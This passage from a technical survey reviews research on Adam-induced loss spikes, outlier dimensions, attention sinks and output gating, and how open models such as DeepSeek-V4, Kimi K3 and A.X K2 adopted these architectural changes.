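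*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) gives evidence that recurrent models can handle longer texts without keeping their state small. The state of a small Mamba-2 model grows with text length. The paper tests a training change called State Passing, in which a sequence starts from the final state of an earlier one instead of from zero. Models trained this way worked on longer texts even though their states were larger at almost every position. The problem was therefore that longer texts produced states unlike those in training, and the paper traces this shift to particular layers and heads.

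*LongMamba* (2025) finds that Mamba can also forget too much. Some channels of its state normally retain information across a whole training text but lose it over longer ones. If such a channel keeps 99.9 percent of its value at each token, it holds 14 percent of the original value after 2,000 tokens but only about a ten-millionth after 16,000. The paper's method lets these channels retain information for longer without retraining, so it changes a finished model and doesn't count here as a redesign.

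One model can have both faults, because its channels retain information for different lengths of time. The State Passing experiment separates two explanations that a plot of the state's size would not have distinguished. It also led to a change in training that addresses the cause and leaves the large numbers alone.

### Loss spikes that begin in the optimizer

Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It keeps a running average m of that weight's gradient g and another, v, of the squared gradient:

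v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²

It then moves the weight by a distance proportional to m/√v. If the gradients become very small for a while, v shrinks and the updates become larger relative to the gradient. With β₂ = 0.999, a thousand training steps with negligible gradients reduce v to 37 percent of its former value, which makes the update about 65 percent larger relative to the gradient.

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found this pattern in a small transformer. Before each of seven loss spikes, v had been shrinking by 0.1 percent per step in the embedding and value matrices, as it does when new gradients add almost nothing to it. Adam's updates eventually became too large for the curvature of the loss. Lowering β₂, which lets v adapt faster, reduced the spikes.

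An earlier paper, *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023), had located the warning sign in the patch-embedding layer, which turns pieces of an image into vectors. Of 15 loss spikes in a very large vision transformer, 14 came one to eight steps after that layer's gradients jumped in size relative to Adam's running average. A layer from the middle of the network showed no such jump before any of the spikes.

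These studies explain in considerable detail why the optimizer's updates went wrong, but they reveal very little about how a trained network processes an image or a text.

### Outlier dimensions and Adam

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) is the study that most closely connects Adam to interpretability. In the idealized picture of the residual stream, no coordinate has a special role, but Tim Dettmers had reported that a few coordinates in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. To find out why these outliers line up with single coordinates, the three Anthropic researchers trained language models with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates contained outliers.

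They used kurtosis as a measure. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a vector's standardized values, and it rises steeply when a few values are extreme. If the model's features pointed in directions unrelated to the coordinates, the kurtosis should be about 3, as for a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the vectors brought it down to almost exactly 3.

They then tested two possible causes of the outliers. The first was layer normalization, which ordinarily multiplies each coordinate by its own gain. They trained a model with one gain for all coordinates, and the outliers remained. The second was rounding error. Rotating all the trained model's matrices that read from or write to the residual stream hardly changed its loss, so the model is unlikely to have used particular coordinates to preserve precision. As a further test, they trained a model with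 a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the computation inside the layers. The outliers disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates that the layers used, and the model performed as well as one without the rotation.

Adam was the remaining candidate. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.1. Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, so it moves both weights by about the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). Plain gradient descent would follow the gradient, almost entirely along the first axis. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, gradient descent takes the same step as before, but Adam now moves along the original first axis, as gradient descent does. Adam's updates therefore depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had ruled out alternatives without training a model with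 a different optimizer. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) cites their study as its main motivation, pursues their suggestion of comparing Adam with gradient descent, and concludes that Adam is the cause.

### Training a model without outliers

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the diagnosis to design a training method in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They wanted models to work with 4-bit numbers, and they draw on quantization research, where outliers had long been a practical problem. They also cite both studies of Adam to explain why they changed the optimizer.

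The recipe replaces Adam with Muon for most weights because Muon does not rescale each weight separately. It also gives each normalization layer a single gain, much like the modified layer that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had tested. The embeddings (the table of starting vectors for tokens) still train with Adam for efficiency. Two added learned matrices, one after the embeddings and one before the output, spread any outliers from the embeddings over many coordinates.

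The researchers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis in the table is kurtosis minus 3, so a value near zero means no outliers. The last two columns show perplexity on Wikipedia text at normal precision and with all numbers in 4 bits.

| Training setup | Excess kurtosis | Normal precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | about 80,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | about 10,000 |
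| Muon for everything | 361.35 | 11.7 | about 800,000 |
| Muon plus one of the other two changes | 66.69 or 703.23 | 11.2 or 12.3 | 44.2 or 114.6 |
| Full recipe | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

Changing the optimizer alone hardly helped, so Adam is at most part of the explanation. Only the full recipe kept kurtosis near zero throughout training. This fits the earlier finding by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah that a single gain was not enough under Adam. Park and colleagues infer that outliers spread through the network once they begin to form anywhere.

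They then trained a model on a trillion tokens, about 2 percent more slowly than with Adam. Quantized to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 percent on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 percent for an otherwise similar model trained with Adam. The practical advantage is much smaller if one can modify the Adam model after training. With SpinQuant, which rotates the coordinates of a finished model, 4-bit perplexity was 14.94 for the Adam model and 13.66 for the outlier-free model.

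The outlier-free model still had attention sinks. Bondarenko and colleagues had explained outliers as a by-product of heads that leave the residual stream nearly unchanged by pushing most of their logits far below zero. Park and colleagues found that heads in their model instead give the sink token a higher logit than the rest, without extreme values in either direction. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so both methods can concentrate attention on the sink token. Attention sinks therefore do not require massive activations or other large values in the residual stream.

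*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that a network can use outliers to turn down a token's signal, because one huge coordinate in a vector makes normalization shrink all the others. If a vector has a thousand values of 1 and one of them rises to 100, the others fall to about 0.3 after normalization. When a learned gate on the normalized vector does this rescaling instead, outliers stay small throughout training. With 4-bit numbers, the gated version lost 1.23 points on benchmarks, compared with 2.76 for a version that adds a learned scale for each coordinate. According to the paper, large values in that learned scale replace the outliers.

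According to the paper's subtitle, this kind of rescaling is essential, but Park and colleagues' model had no outliers and performed about as well as the standard one at normal precision. It may have achieved the rescaling in some other way. The evidence better supports the more modest view that networks need some way to adjust the size of their signals. Park and colleagues found that fixing the normalization scale at 1 made training unstable later. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) compares two runs of a 162-million-parameter model that differ only in whether the normalization layers have learned gains. Only the run without gains had sudden loss spikes. Learned gains prevented instability in this experiment, although the gains that the Nvidia model's developers removed from its queries and keys were a source of it.

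### Whether this work counts as interpretability

These cases belong in this report because several teams traced a training failure, visible only as a jump in the loss, to a particular operation and changed that operation as a result. The link from finding to redesign is easier to establish here than for many architectures, because the same people did both and the redesign acts on the quantity they measured. Zhai and colleagues also manipulated attention to see whether training would fail, which is the kind of causal intervention that Barez and colleagues require of a mechanistic analysis.

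The main objection is that most of these engineers never asked what the affected parts of the network computed. They could normalize queries and keys, or clip weights at 100, without knowing whether a head copies names or attends to the first token. Large values can also be harmless, as in Jamba-1.5, or useful, as in heads with attention sinks.

Under the definition at the start of this report, an observation counts if it identifies a component and what it does. QK-Clip and the normalization layers in Jamba do not qualify because they came from the discovery that certain values were too large. The same is largely true of QK normalization, although later research explained more of the failure it prevents. The work on entropy collapse is a borderline case because it shows how attention can destabilize training but not what the heads do.

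The research on outlier dimensions has the best claim to have changed how models are built, even though it explains where the outliers come from and not what they are for. It set out to answer a question raised by a theory of how transformers represent information, and Park and colleagues later cited the answer as a reason for choosing a different optimizer. Its influence was limited, though, because they also had other sources for the idea and needed two further changes to make it work. The Kimi Team chose Muon because models trained with it learn more from each token, and had to invent QK-Clip to handle the logits that Muon produced.

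## Controlled training comparisons of attention with and without sinks

Training comparisons that change only the attention design can test whether attention sinks harm a model, which the histories of these fixes don't show. Most of these comparisons concern the output gate, which Bondarenko and colleagues proposed in 2023.

### Where to put the gate

The most extensive comparison is by Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They trained more than 30 variants of two language models on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 2.5 billion. The other was a dense model, in which every token uses all 1.7 billion parameters. Their gate has the form

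Y′ = Y ⊙ sigmoid(XW)

where Y is the quantity that the gate scales, X is the normalized vector entering the attention block, and W is a learned matrix. Qiu and colleagues tried the gate on the queries, the keys, the values, the output of each head, and the result of the output matrix.

Gating each head's output worked best. In mixture-of-experts models trained on 400 billion tokens, it lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 58.79 to 60.82 percent. Gating the values lowered perplexity to 5.820, and gating at the other three positions lowered it by less than 0.05.

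Added size does not explain the gain. The best gate adds 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A version with a single gate value per head adds just 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.792.

The gate improved the dense model less, lowering its perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 after 3.5 trillion training tokens, but it made training more stable. At a learning rate of 0.008, a 48-layer version diverged without the gate but reached a perplexity of 7.078 with it, which was lower than at a rate of 0.0053 with or without the gate.

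The gate also nearly eliminated attention sinks. In the mixture-of-experts model, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. The largest activation in each layer, averaged across layers, fell from 1,053 to 94.

Qiu and colleagues set out to study what gates contribute, which was hard to tell from earlier models because they often combined gates with other changes. One such design, Switch Heads, uses gates to choose among several versions of a head, but it kept much of its advantage with only one version to choose from. This suggested that the gate itself was useful. The researchers examined sinks only after finding that most gate values were close to zero, which led them to suspect that a gated head no longer needs a sink.

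Research on sinks therefore helped explain this redesign but did not prompt it. However, Bondarenko and colleagues had earlier developed their own gate by studying idle heads, and Qiu and colleagues name that work as the closest to theirs.

### Nonlinearity and closed gates

Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. One concerns the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O. In an ordinary head, nothing nonlinear happens to the values between these two matrices, so they act as one:

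Σ_j a_ij (x_j W_V) W_O = Σ_j a_ij x_j (W_V W_O)

The combined matrix can pass on at most as many independent directions as the head has dimensions, here 128. A nonlinear step between the two matrices lets the head compute functions that no single matrix can. This explains why a gate after the output matrix hardly helped. It also fits the result with RMSNorm, which is nonlinear and adds almost no parameters. Applying RMSNorm to each head's output, with no other change, lowered perplexity to 5.847 and gave about two thirds of the improvement from the best gate.

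Their other reason is that the gate is closed most of the time, with an average value of 0.116. To test this, they trained a model whose gate could not fall below 0.5, along with several other variants of the mixture-of-experts model.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Average largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Head output, one value per coordinate | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
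| Head output, one value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Head output, same values for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Head output, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Head output, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The gate on the values reduced massive activations almost as much as the best gate did, but it left 29.7 percent of attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks do not require massive activations. The gate only partly separated the two, because it also reduced attention on the first token by more than a third.

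The position of the gate suggests why the sink survived. A gate on the values depends on the token being attended to, so it has the same setting for every later token that attends to it. A head's output may be useful to one of those later tokens but not to the next, and only a gate that depends on the receiving token can open for one and close for the other. A gate shared by all heads is similarly limited, because it can't close one head while leaving another open.

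The table also shows that perplexity and sinks are only loosely related. The gate that could not close left the sink almost intact but still achieved nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. With a gate shared across heads, 30.1 percent of attention went to the first token, compared with 7.3 percent with separate gates, but perplexity differed by only 0.009.

### Sinks and massive activations can exist separately

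Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner separation in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, mostly on 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the setup at a time. Following Gu and colleagues, they measured the percentage of heads that have a sink. Their baseline of 46.0 percent is close to the 46.7 percent that Qiu and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things.

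| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Block outputs also normalized | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Output gate, one value per coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 on | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
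| Loss counted only from position 2,048 on | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the link between huge activations and attention sinks to the pre-norm layout, where a huge value from an early block stays in the residual stream until something cancels it. In the Llama and Qwen models they examined, one or a few blocks near the end do this by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. Normalizing each block's output keeps huge values from entering the stream. This reduced the largest activation by 86 percent but hardly changed the number of heads with sinks.

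Under normalization, one huge coordinate makes the others shrink. DynamicTanh prevents this by squashing each coordinate separately, but sinks still formed in 61 percent of heads. Park and colleagues' outlier-free model also had sinks. Massive activations are thus one way to make a sink, but sinks can also form without them.

By contrast, the last two rows of the table show that when the loss covered only predictions from position 1,024 on, fewer heads had sinks, but the largest activation was ten times the baseline. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, since a head can ignore distant text by attending to the first token.

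This result seems to conflict with Barbero and colleagues' over-mixing account. Over-mixing should be worst late in a long text, so a model trained only on late predictions should need sinks more. However, the sinks may have moved to other tokens. Any token that doesn't contribute to the loss is free to serve as a sink, and Gu and colleagues' measure would miss these sinks because it covers only the first token. The enormous activations suggest that some tokens still had a special role.

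Head size also had a large effect. With 32 heads, the share of heads with a sink rose from 4.1 percent with 8-dimensional keys to 46.0 percent with 128-dimensional keys. Small heads also make a weaker model, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues repeated the test with the total number of dimensions fixed. The share was then 11.0 percent with 512 heads of size 8 and 52.1 percent with 16 heads of size 256. They explain that a larger key space has room to keep the sink's key far from all other keys, in a position that most queries can match.

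The gating experiments support the idea that sinks act as makeshift gates. A gate that depended on the current vector almost eliminated sinks when each head had its own gate values. A learned gate that ignored the input left sinks in 42.2 percent of heads, and one that depended only on the token's position left them in 41.1 percent. A fixed gate can't replace a sink because how much a head should write changes from token to token.

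### Sink logits compared with gates

A sink logit also lets a head write almost nothing, and it can be rewritten as a gate. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) analyzes both ordinary attention and attention with a sink logit as implicit gating. If z_k is the head's score for token k and s is the sink logit, then

output with sink logit = sigmoid(L − s) × ordinary softmax output

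where L = log Σ_k exp(z_k). In the earlier example of three irrelevant tokens and s = 4, L is about 1.1 and the gate is sigmoid(−2.9), which gives the same 5 percent. An ordinary sink with a value of zero works the same way, with the first token's score in place of s and L computed over the remaining tokens.

A sink logit thus acts as a gate controlled entirely by the attention scores. The head can close it only by lowering its scores for all the real tokens. An output gate has its own weights, so it can close regardless of the scores, and it can also scale each coordinate of the output differently.

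*Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) compared two versions of a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters, one with a single gate value for each attention head and one with learned sink tokens that did not depend on the input. Three quarters of the attention layers could attend only to the last 512 tokens. After about 250 billion training tokens, the gated version averaged 64.4 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 62.5 percent for the sink-token version, and scored higher on all six. The comparison did not include a model with neither, so it doesn't show how much either improved on plain attention.

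*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes adding a sink logit to a pilot model with 10 billion parameters and comparing it with a baseline. The sink logit took most of the surplus attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. Perplexity did not consistently improve, and the final design leaves the sink logit out.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, tried to separate what a gate does from what a sink logit does. Wang distinguishes abstention, in which a head withholds its output, from noise filtering, in which it weakens individual value vectors because of what they contain. A gate g_j on the values does some of both, because

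Σ_j a_ij g_j v_j = Z_i Σ_j (a_ij g_j / Z_i) v_j, with Z_i = Σ_j a_ij g_j

If a head attends equally to two tokens whose gates are 0.9 and 0.1, then Z_i is 0.5, so the output is scaled by 0.5. The tokens contribute in a ratio of 9 to 1 instead of equally.

Wang trained models of four sizes, with three runs per variant. The table shows the reduction in loss, in nats, from adding a sink logit to plain attention, and the further reduction from adding a gate that takes each value vector as input.

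| Parameters | Sink logit | Value gate added to sink logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 | 0.0036 |
| 50 million | 0.0068 | 0.0065 |
| 124 million | 0.0052 | 0.0054 |
| 350 million | 0.0103 | 0.0089 |

The benefit of the sink logit shrank as models grew to 124 million parameters. The result at 350 million is unreliable because one run improved by 0.0271 and the other two by less than 0.003. Still, the share of attention going to the sink logit rose from 12 percent in the smallest models to 54 percent in the largest. Wang's explanation is that larger models with plain attention get better at imitating abstention. The plain model put 11 percent of its attention on the first token at 350 million parameters, up from 6 percent at 124 million, and the first token's value vector was shorter relative to the others.

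Wang also found that a sink logit removed the first-token sink but a value gate did not. At 124 million parameters, the first token received 6.0 percent of attention in the plain model, 0.5 percent with a sink logit and 7.1 percent with a value gate. The value-gate result agrees with that of Qiu and colleagues. The sink-logit result does not fully carry over to larger models, since the MiniMax pilot and gpt-oss-20b both still had sinks on their first token.

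Wang tested whether value gates filter noise by adding value vectors from unrelated positions to the shortest value vectors in trained models. With a moderate amount of this noise, the loss rose by 0.110 in the plain model, 0.021 with a sink logit and 0.042 with a gate that depends only on a value vector's length. The model with the sink logit put 20 percent of its attention on the corrupted vectors, compared with 36 percent in the plain model. The gated model put 44 percent on them, so the gate must have weakened them. With twice as much noise, the corrupted vectors were long enough to pass this gate, and the gated model did worse than the plain one.

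### The gradient account of gating

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, examine how the output gate affects training. During training, each token sends a gradient back to the value vectors it attended to, in proportion to its attention weights. A first token that every later token attends to collects gradients from all of them:

gradient at v_1 = Σ_t a_t1 Γ_t δ_t

Here δ_t is the gradient arriving at the head's gated output for token t, and Γ_t contains the gate values for that token. Without a gate, Γ_t is the identity. If a thousand tokens each place half their attention on the first token and have identical gradients δ_t of length 1, the sum has length 500 without a gate and 50 with all gates at 0.1.

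Kim and colleagues build on a proposal by Chen and Yao that massive activations are a response to this concentration of gradients. Normalization passes back a smaller gradient when the vector entering it is longer, so a very long first-token vector reduces the gradient that reaches that token.

Kim and colleagues trained a model with 410 million parameters with and without the gate. The gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 8.4 to 1.3 percent, the largest activation from 320 to 67.4, and the gradient at the first token's value vector from 25.4 to 5.67 times the average for other tokens. In a gated model with a billion parameters, they recomputed this gradient as if the gate were absent, keeping the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed. The actual gradient was much smaller than the recomputed one in every layer, so the gate reduces it even when attention stays on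 the first token.

This could explain why a gate on the values removes massive activations but leaves much of the sink. Such a gate scales the gradient that reaches the value vector, and it can do so without changing any attention weight. The explanation fits less well with the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained on late predictions, where fewer heads had sinks but activations grew tenfold. A more direct test would scale only the gradients during training and leave the forward computation unchanged.

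Kim and colleagues also studied how the gate affects the forward computation. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs vary together in a recognizable pattern. The gate preserved 74 percent of the standardized variance in patterns closely aligned with the sink and 94.5 percent in the least aligned ones. When the researchers replaced each head's gate values with their average, the figures rose to 95.7 and 99 percent, so the gate does more than shrink the whole output.

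### A gate that stayed open

Gating does not always remove sinks. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained models of about a million parameters to find a value hidden in artificial texts of 96 tokens, then tested them on texts of up to 768. The first token received 31.6 percent of attention without a gate and 26.1 percent with one. This difference is small compared with the variation between three runs of the ungated model, which gave 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 percent. Gating did halve the largest activations, averaged over the layers.

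These models may have kept their sinks because their gates were open most of the time. The gate values averaged 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model. When Qiu and colleagues prevented the gate from closing, their model also kept its sink. A gate makes sinks unnecessary only if the model learns to close it, and these models were probably too small or too briefly trained to learn this.

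Rizwan and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed the training objective. The ungated model was normally trained to predict every token as well as the hidden value. When they trained it only on its final answer, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6 to 4.9 percent, with almost identical results across the three runs. They reason that a head needs a sink at positions where the model must produce an output but the head has nothing useful to read, and that the new objective removes most of these positions.

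Accuracy hardly changed, from 32.0 to 33.3 percent, but neither version had learned the task well. Picking one of the four values in the text at random would score 25 percent. The small change therefore doesn't show that the sink was useless. The result partly agrees with that of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in that whether sinks form depends on which predictions count toward the loss as well as on the architecture.

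Much of the apparent disagreement about gating comes from differences in size, training and measurement.

| Study | Parameters | Measure | Without gate | With output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 15 billion | Attention on first token | 46.7% | 4.8% |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | 7 billion | Heads with a sink | 46.0% | 4.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | 410 million | Attention on first token | 8.4% | 1.3% |
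| Rizwan and colleagues | About 1 million | Attention on first token | 31.6% | 26.1% |

In the three larger models, the gate removed more than 80 percent of the sink by either measure. The smallest model also differs from them in having a strong sink for its size. This may be due to its artificial text, because half of the filler was random and gave the heads nothing useful to attend to. In a single trial run with only 15 percent random filler, the first token received 9.5 percent of attention.

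### Whether sinks harm a model

There is little sign that sinks improve a model's predictions at text lengths it has been trained on. Sun, Canziani and colleagues nearly eliminated sinks with a gate, and perplexity only fell from 10.1 to 10.0. Their better-trained models tended to have more sinks. Doubling the training data raised the share of heads with a sink from 46.0 to 63.3 percent and improved perplexity to 9.5.

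The best evidence that sinks do harm comes from extending models to longer texts. Qiu and colleagues trained their dense models further on texts of 32,000 tokens and tested them with RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks for long texts. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model scored 79.77 and the ungated one 79.50. The researchers then used YaRN, which rescales a model's position encoding, to extend both models to 128,000 tokens. At that length, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ungated one 31.65. After the extension, scores at 32,000 tokens also fell, to 72.88 for the gated model and 37.94 for the ungated one.

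Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model relies on finely adjusted scores for the first token, and that YaRN disturbs these scores more than the gate values. This is plausible, but they did not run the test on a gated model that had kept its sink. The gate may protect the model in some other way, so the result is clearer evidence that gating helps than that sinks do harm.

Unstable training seems to come more from massive activations than from sinks. In one of Qiu and colleagues' dense models, a learning rate of 0.008 raised perplexity to 9.195, and normalizing the block outputs brought it back down to 7.407. In the experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, normalizing the block outputs greatly reduced massive activations but left the sinks in place. Earlier work had found that large values also make quantization harder, which is another practical reason to remove them even if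 the sinks stay.

### Where the gain comes from

The improvement in perplexity comes mainly from the gate's nonlinear, input-dependent scaling, and only a small part of it can come from removing sinks. Normalizing the head outputs gave two thirds of the improvement without any gate, and a gate that could not close gave nearly half of it with the sink intact. The sink logit lets a head output nothing directly, but it brought no consistent gain in the 10-billion-parameter pilot because a large model can already suppress a head's output well enough.

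Letting the gate close further, to values below 0.5, improved perplexity from 5.900 to 5.761, and input-dependent gates did better than a fixed one. But the shared gate achieved 85 percent of the full improvement even though the first token still received 30.1 percent of attention. The improvement probably comes from being able to suppress the right part of an output at the right token, and the disappearance of the sink is largely a side effect.

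Wang's account explains only part of this. According to Wang, a gate with one value per head can only let the head abstain, which should help little in a large model. Yet in Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter model, such a gate reached a perplexity of 5.792, slightly better than the 5.808 of a comparable gate on the values. The sink logit also scales a head's output by a single number, so the difference may lie in what controls that number. For an output gate, it depends on the token's whole vector, while for a sink logit it depends only on the attention scores. Training plain attention, a sink logit and a per-head gate side by side in one large model would test this.

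The size of the gain also depends on the model. The gate lowered perplexity by 4.4 percent in Qiu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model but by 0.8 percent in their dense model after 3.5 trillion tokens, close to the 1 percent that Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in theirs. Part of the difference may be because Qiu and colleagues narrowed the dense model's feed-forward blocks to offset the parameters the gate added, but kept the mixture-of-experts model at full size.

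## Released models, citation data and researchers' testimony

The largest model in the training comparisons had 100 billion parameters. Since August 2025, developers have used the same changes in released models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, so they evidently thought the changes were worth including in very expensive training runs. They also give reasons for the changes in their technical reports, though often in a single sentence.

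Outsiders can check whether a model contains sink logits, gates or registers only if its developer publishes the trained weights and the architecture. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architectures of their strongest models, so the record leaves out the most capable systems. Kimi K3 was the largest open model at its release in July 2026, but Kimi (2026) acknowledges in its announcement that K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall.

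### Sink logits, gates and registers in open models

Most entries in the table come from the developers' own documents, including *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The entry for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 relies on a third-party training guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026).

| Model | Date | Redesign | Stated reason or effect | Research on internals cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Sink logit | A head can attend to no token | Xiao and colleagues, with Miller's post |
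| DINOv3 | August 2025 | Four register tokens | Patch norms stay stable | Darcet and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | Output gate in a quarter of the layers | Removes attention sinks | Qiu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | Sink logit | A head's total attention can fall near zero | Xiao and colleagues, with the gpt-oss model card |
| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | Normalized queries and cached vectors | Attention logits do not explode | None |
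| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Output gate in 24 of 93 layers | Better "attention selectivity" | None in the announcement |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | Output gate | Nonlinearity, weaker sinks, better convergence | Qiu and colleagues |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | Gate after normalization | Stability, smaller outliers | A later paper by Qiu and others |
| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | Softplus attention gate | Capability and training stability | None in the architecture overview |

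DeepSeek's developers call the sink logit "the trick of attention sink", describe it in one short paragraph and report no measurement of its effect. They cite both Xiao and colleagues and the gpt-oss model card. Of the two, only gpt-oss used a learned logit, so DeepSeek probably took the formula from there and cited the research as background. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* likewise describes a "GPT-OSS-style" sink logit that its developers tried and then left out.

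Once a prominent model contains a change, other teams can copy it without studying the finding behind it. A citation in a later team's report is therefore weak evidence that the finding prompted that team's decision.

The developers of A.X K2 come closest to naming attention sinks as their reason for changing the architecture. The model has 688 billion parameters and is part of a South Korean government program for domestic AI. Its developers gave each attention head an output gate throughout pretraining and credit the idea to Qiu and colleagues. They say the gate makes the attention output nonlinear, reduces sinks and improves convergence. Qiu and colleagues had found that most of the improvement in perplexity did not depend on removing sinks, so the developers might well have adopted the gate for the other two benefits alone.

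A.X K2's other change offers better evidence of what its developers valued, because they accepted about 5 percent slower training to make it. They placed a learned gate after each normalization step to limit outliers in the residual stream. They report that this made training more stable and improved the model's behavior at low precision, and they could drop the double normalization that the previous model, A.X K1, had needed.

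In Qwen3.5, a quarter of the layers use full attention with an output gate, and the rest use an alternative that takes less compute. *What Broke & Why* argues that the gate matters more in such a model because wasting attention on the first token does more harm when few layers have full attention. That reasoning is open to doubt, because a head that attends to the first token often has no useful information to take from other tokens, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues nearly eliminated such attention sinks with hardly any improvement in perplexity.

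Kimi K3 has a similar mixture. Its model card lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size state, and 24 layers of gated attention. In the announcement, Kimi credits the gated layers with better "attention selectivity" and does not mention attention sinks. Rizwan and colleagues identify the gate as the one Qiu and colleagues studied, and note that K3's technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. Qiu and colleagues measured sinks in models tested on up to 128,000 tokens, whereas K3 accepts a million. It is therefore unknown whether K3's gates remove its sinks at that length.

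Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* compares K3 with K3.1 Pro, which was released in November 2026. In the same 24 layers, the newer model keeps the gate but replaces full attention with a sparse version, in which each token attends to at most 2,048 selected positions. Raschka also lists gated attention in Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta.

K2-Horizon instead uses a softplus gate, log(1 + exp(x)), which is close to zero for very negative inputs but has no upper limit. An input of −4 gives a factor of about 0.02, and an input of 2 gives about 2.1. The gate can therefore suppress a head's output, as the standard gate does, but it can also amplify it. *K2-Horizon* introduces the gate with two other new components, all intended to improve capability and stability, so the stated reason is not specific to idle heads.

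Registers have the clearest path from finding to released model. DINOv3 comes from the same line of models in which Darcet and colleagues found the outliers, and some of those researchers also worked on DINOv3, so they knew about the finding firsthand.

### Changes for stability and cost

DeepSeek-V4 also contains fixes that work for reasons its designers say they do not know. During training, the loss spiked repeatedly, and returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. The team found that the spikes always accompanied outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers. Routing, which chooses the experts for each token, seemed to make the outliers worse.

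One remedy chooses the experts using the model's weights from several steps earlier, which breaks the immediate feedback between outliers and routing. Training is about 20 percent slower while this is on, so the system turns it on only after a spike and later turns it off. The other remedy limits values inside the feed-forward blocks, each of which multiplies a linear part by a gate part. The team kept the linear part between −10 and 10 and capped the gate part at 10, so their product cannot exceed about 100 in size.

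Both remedies stabilized training without harming performance, but the developers write that "a comprehensive theoretical understanding of their underlying mechanisms remains an open question". They knew where the large values arose but not what those values did. These fixes also do not count as interpretability successes under the definition that excluded QK-Clip and Jamba's normalization layers.

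DeepSeek-V4 did not need QK-Clip, because its form of attention, unlike Kimi K2's, let the developers normalize the queries and the cached vectors directly.

Normalization later helped DeepSeek shrink the cache as well. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calculates how large a value in the normalized cache can become. Each cached vector has 512 numbers, and the largest learned gain is about 1, so no number can exceed roughly √512, or 22.6. The largest observed in training was around 10. DeepSeek's 4-bit format can represent values up to 2,688, so the developers dropped an extra scaling factor and saw no measurable loss of accuracy. They used knowledge of how large the internal values get, but did not need to know what the model computes with them.

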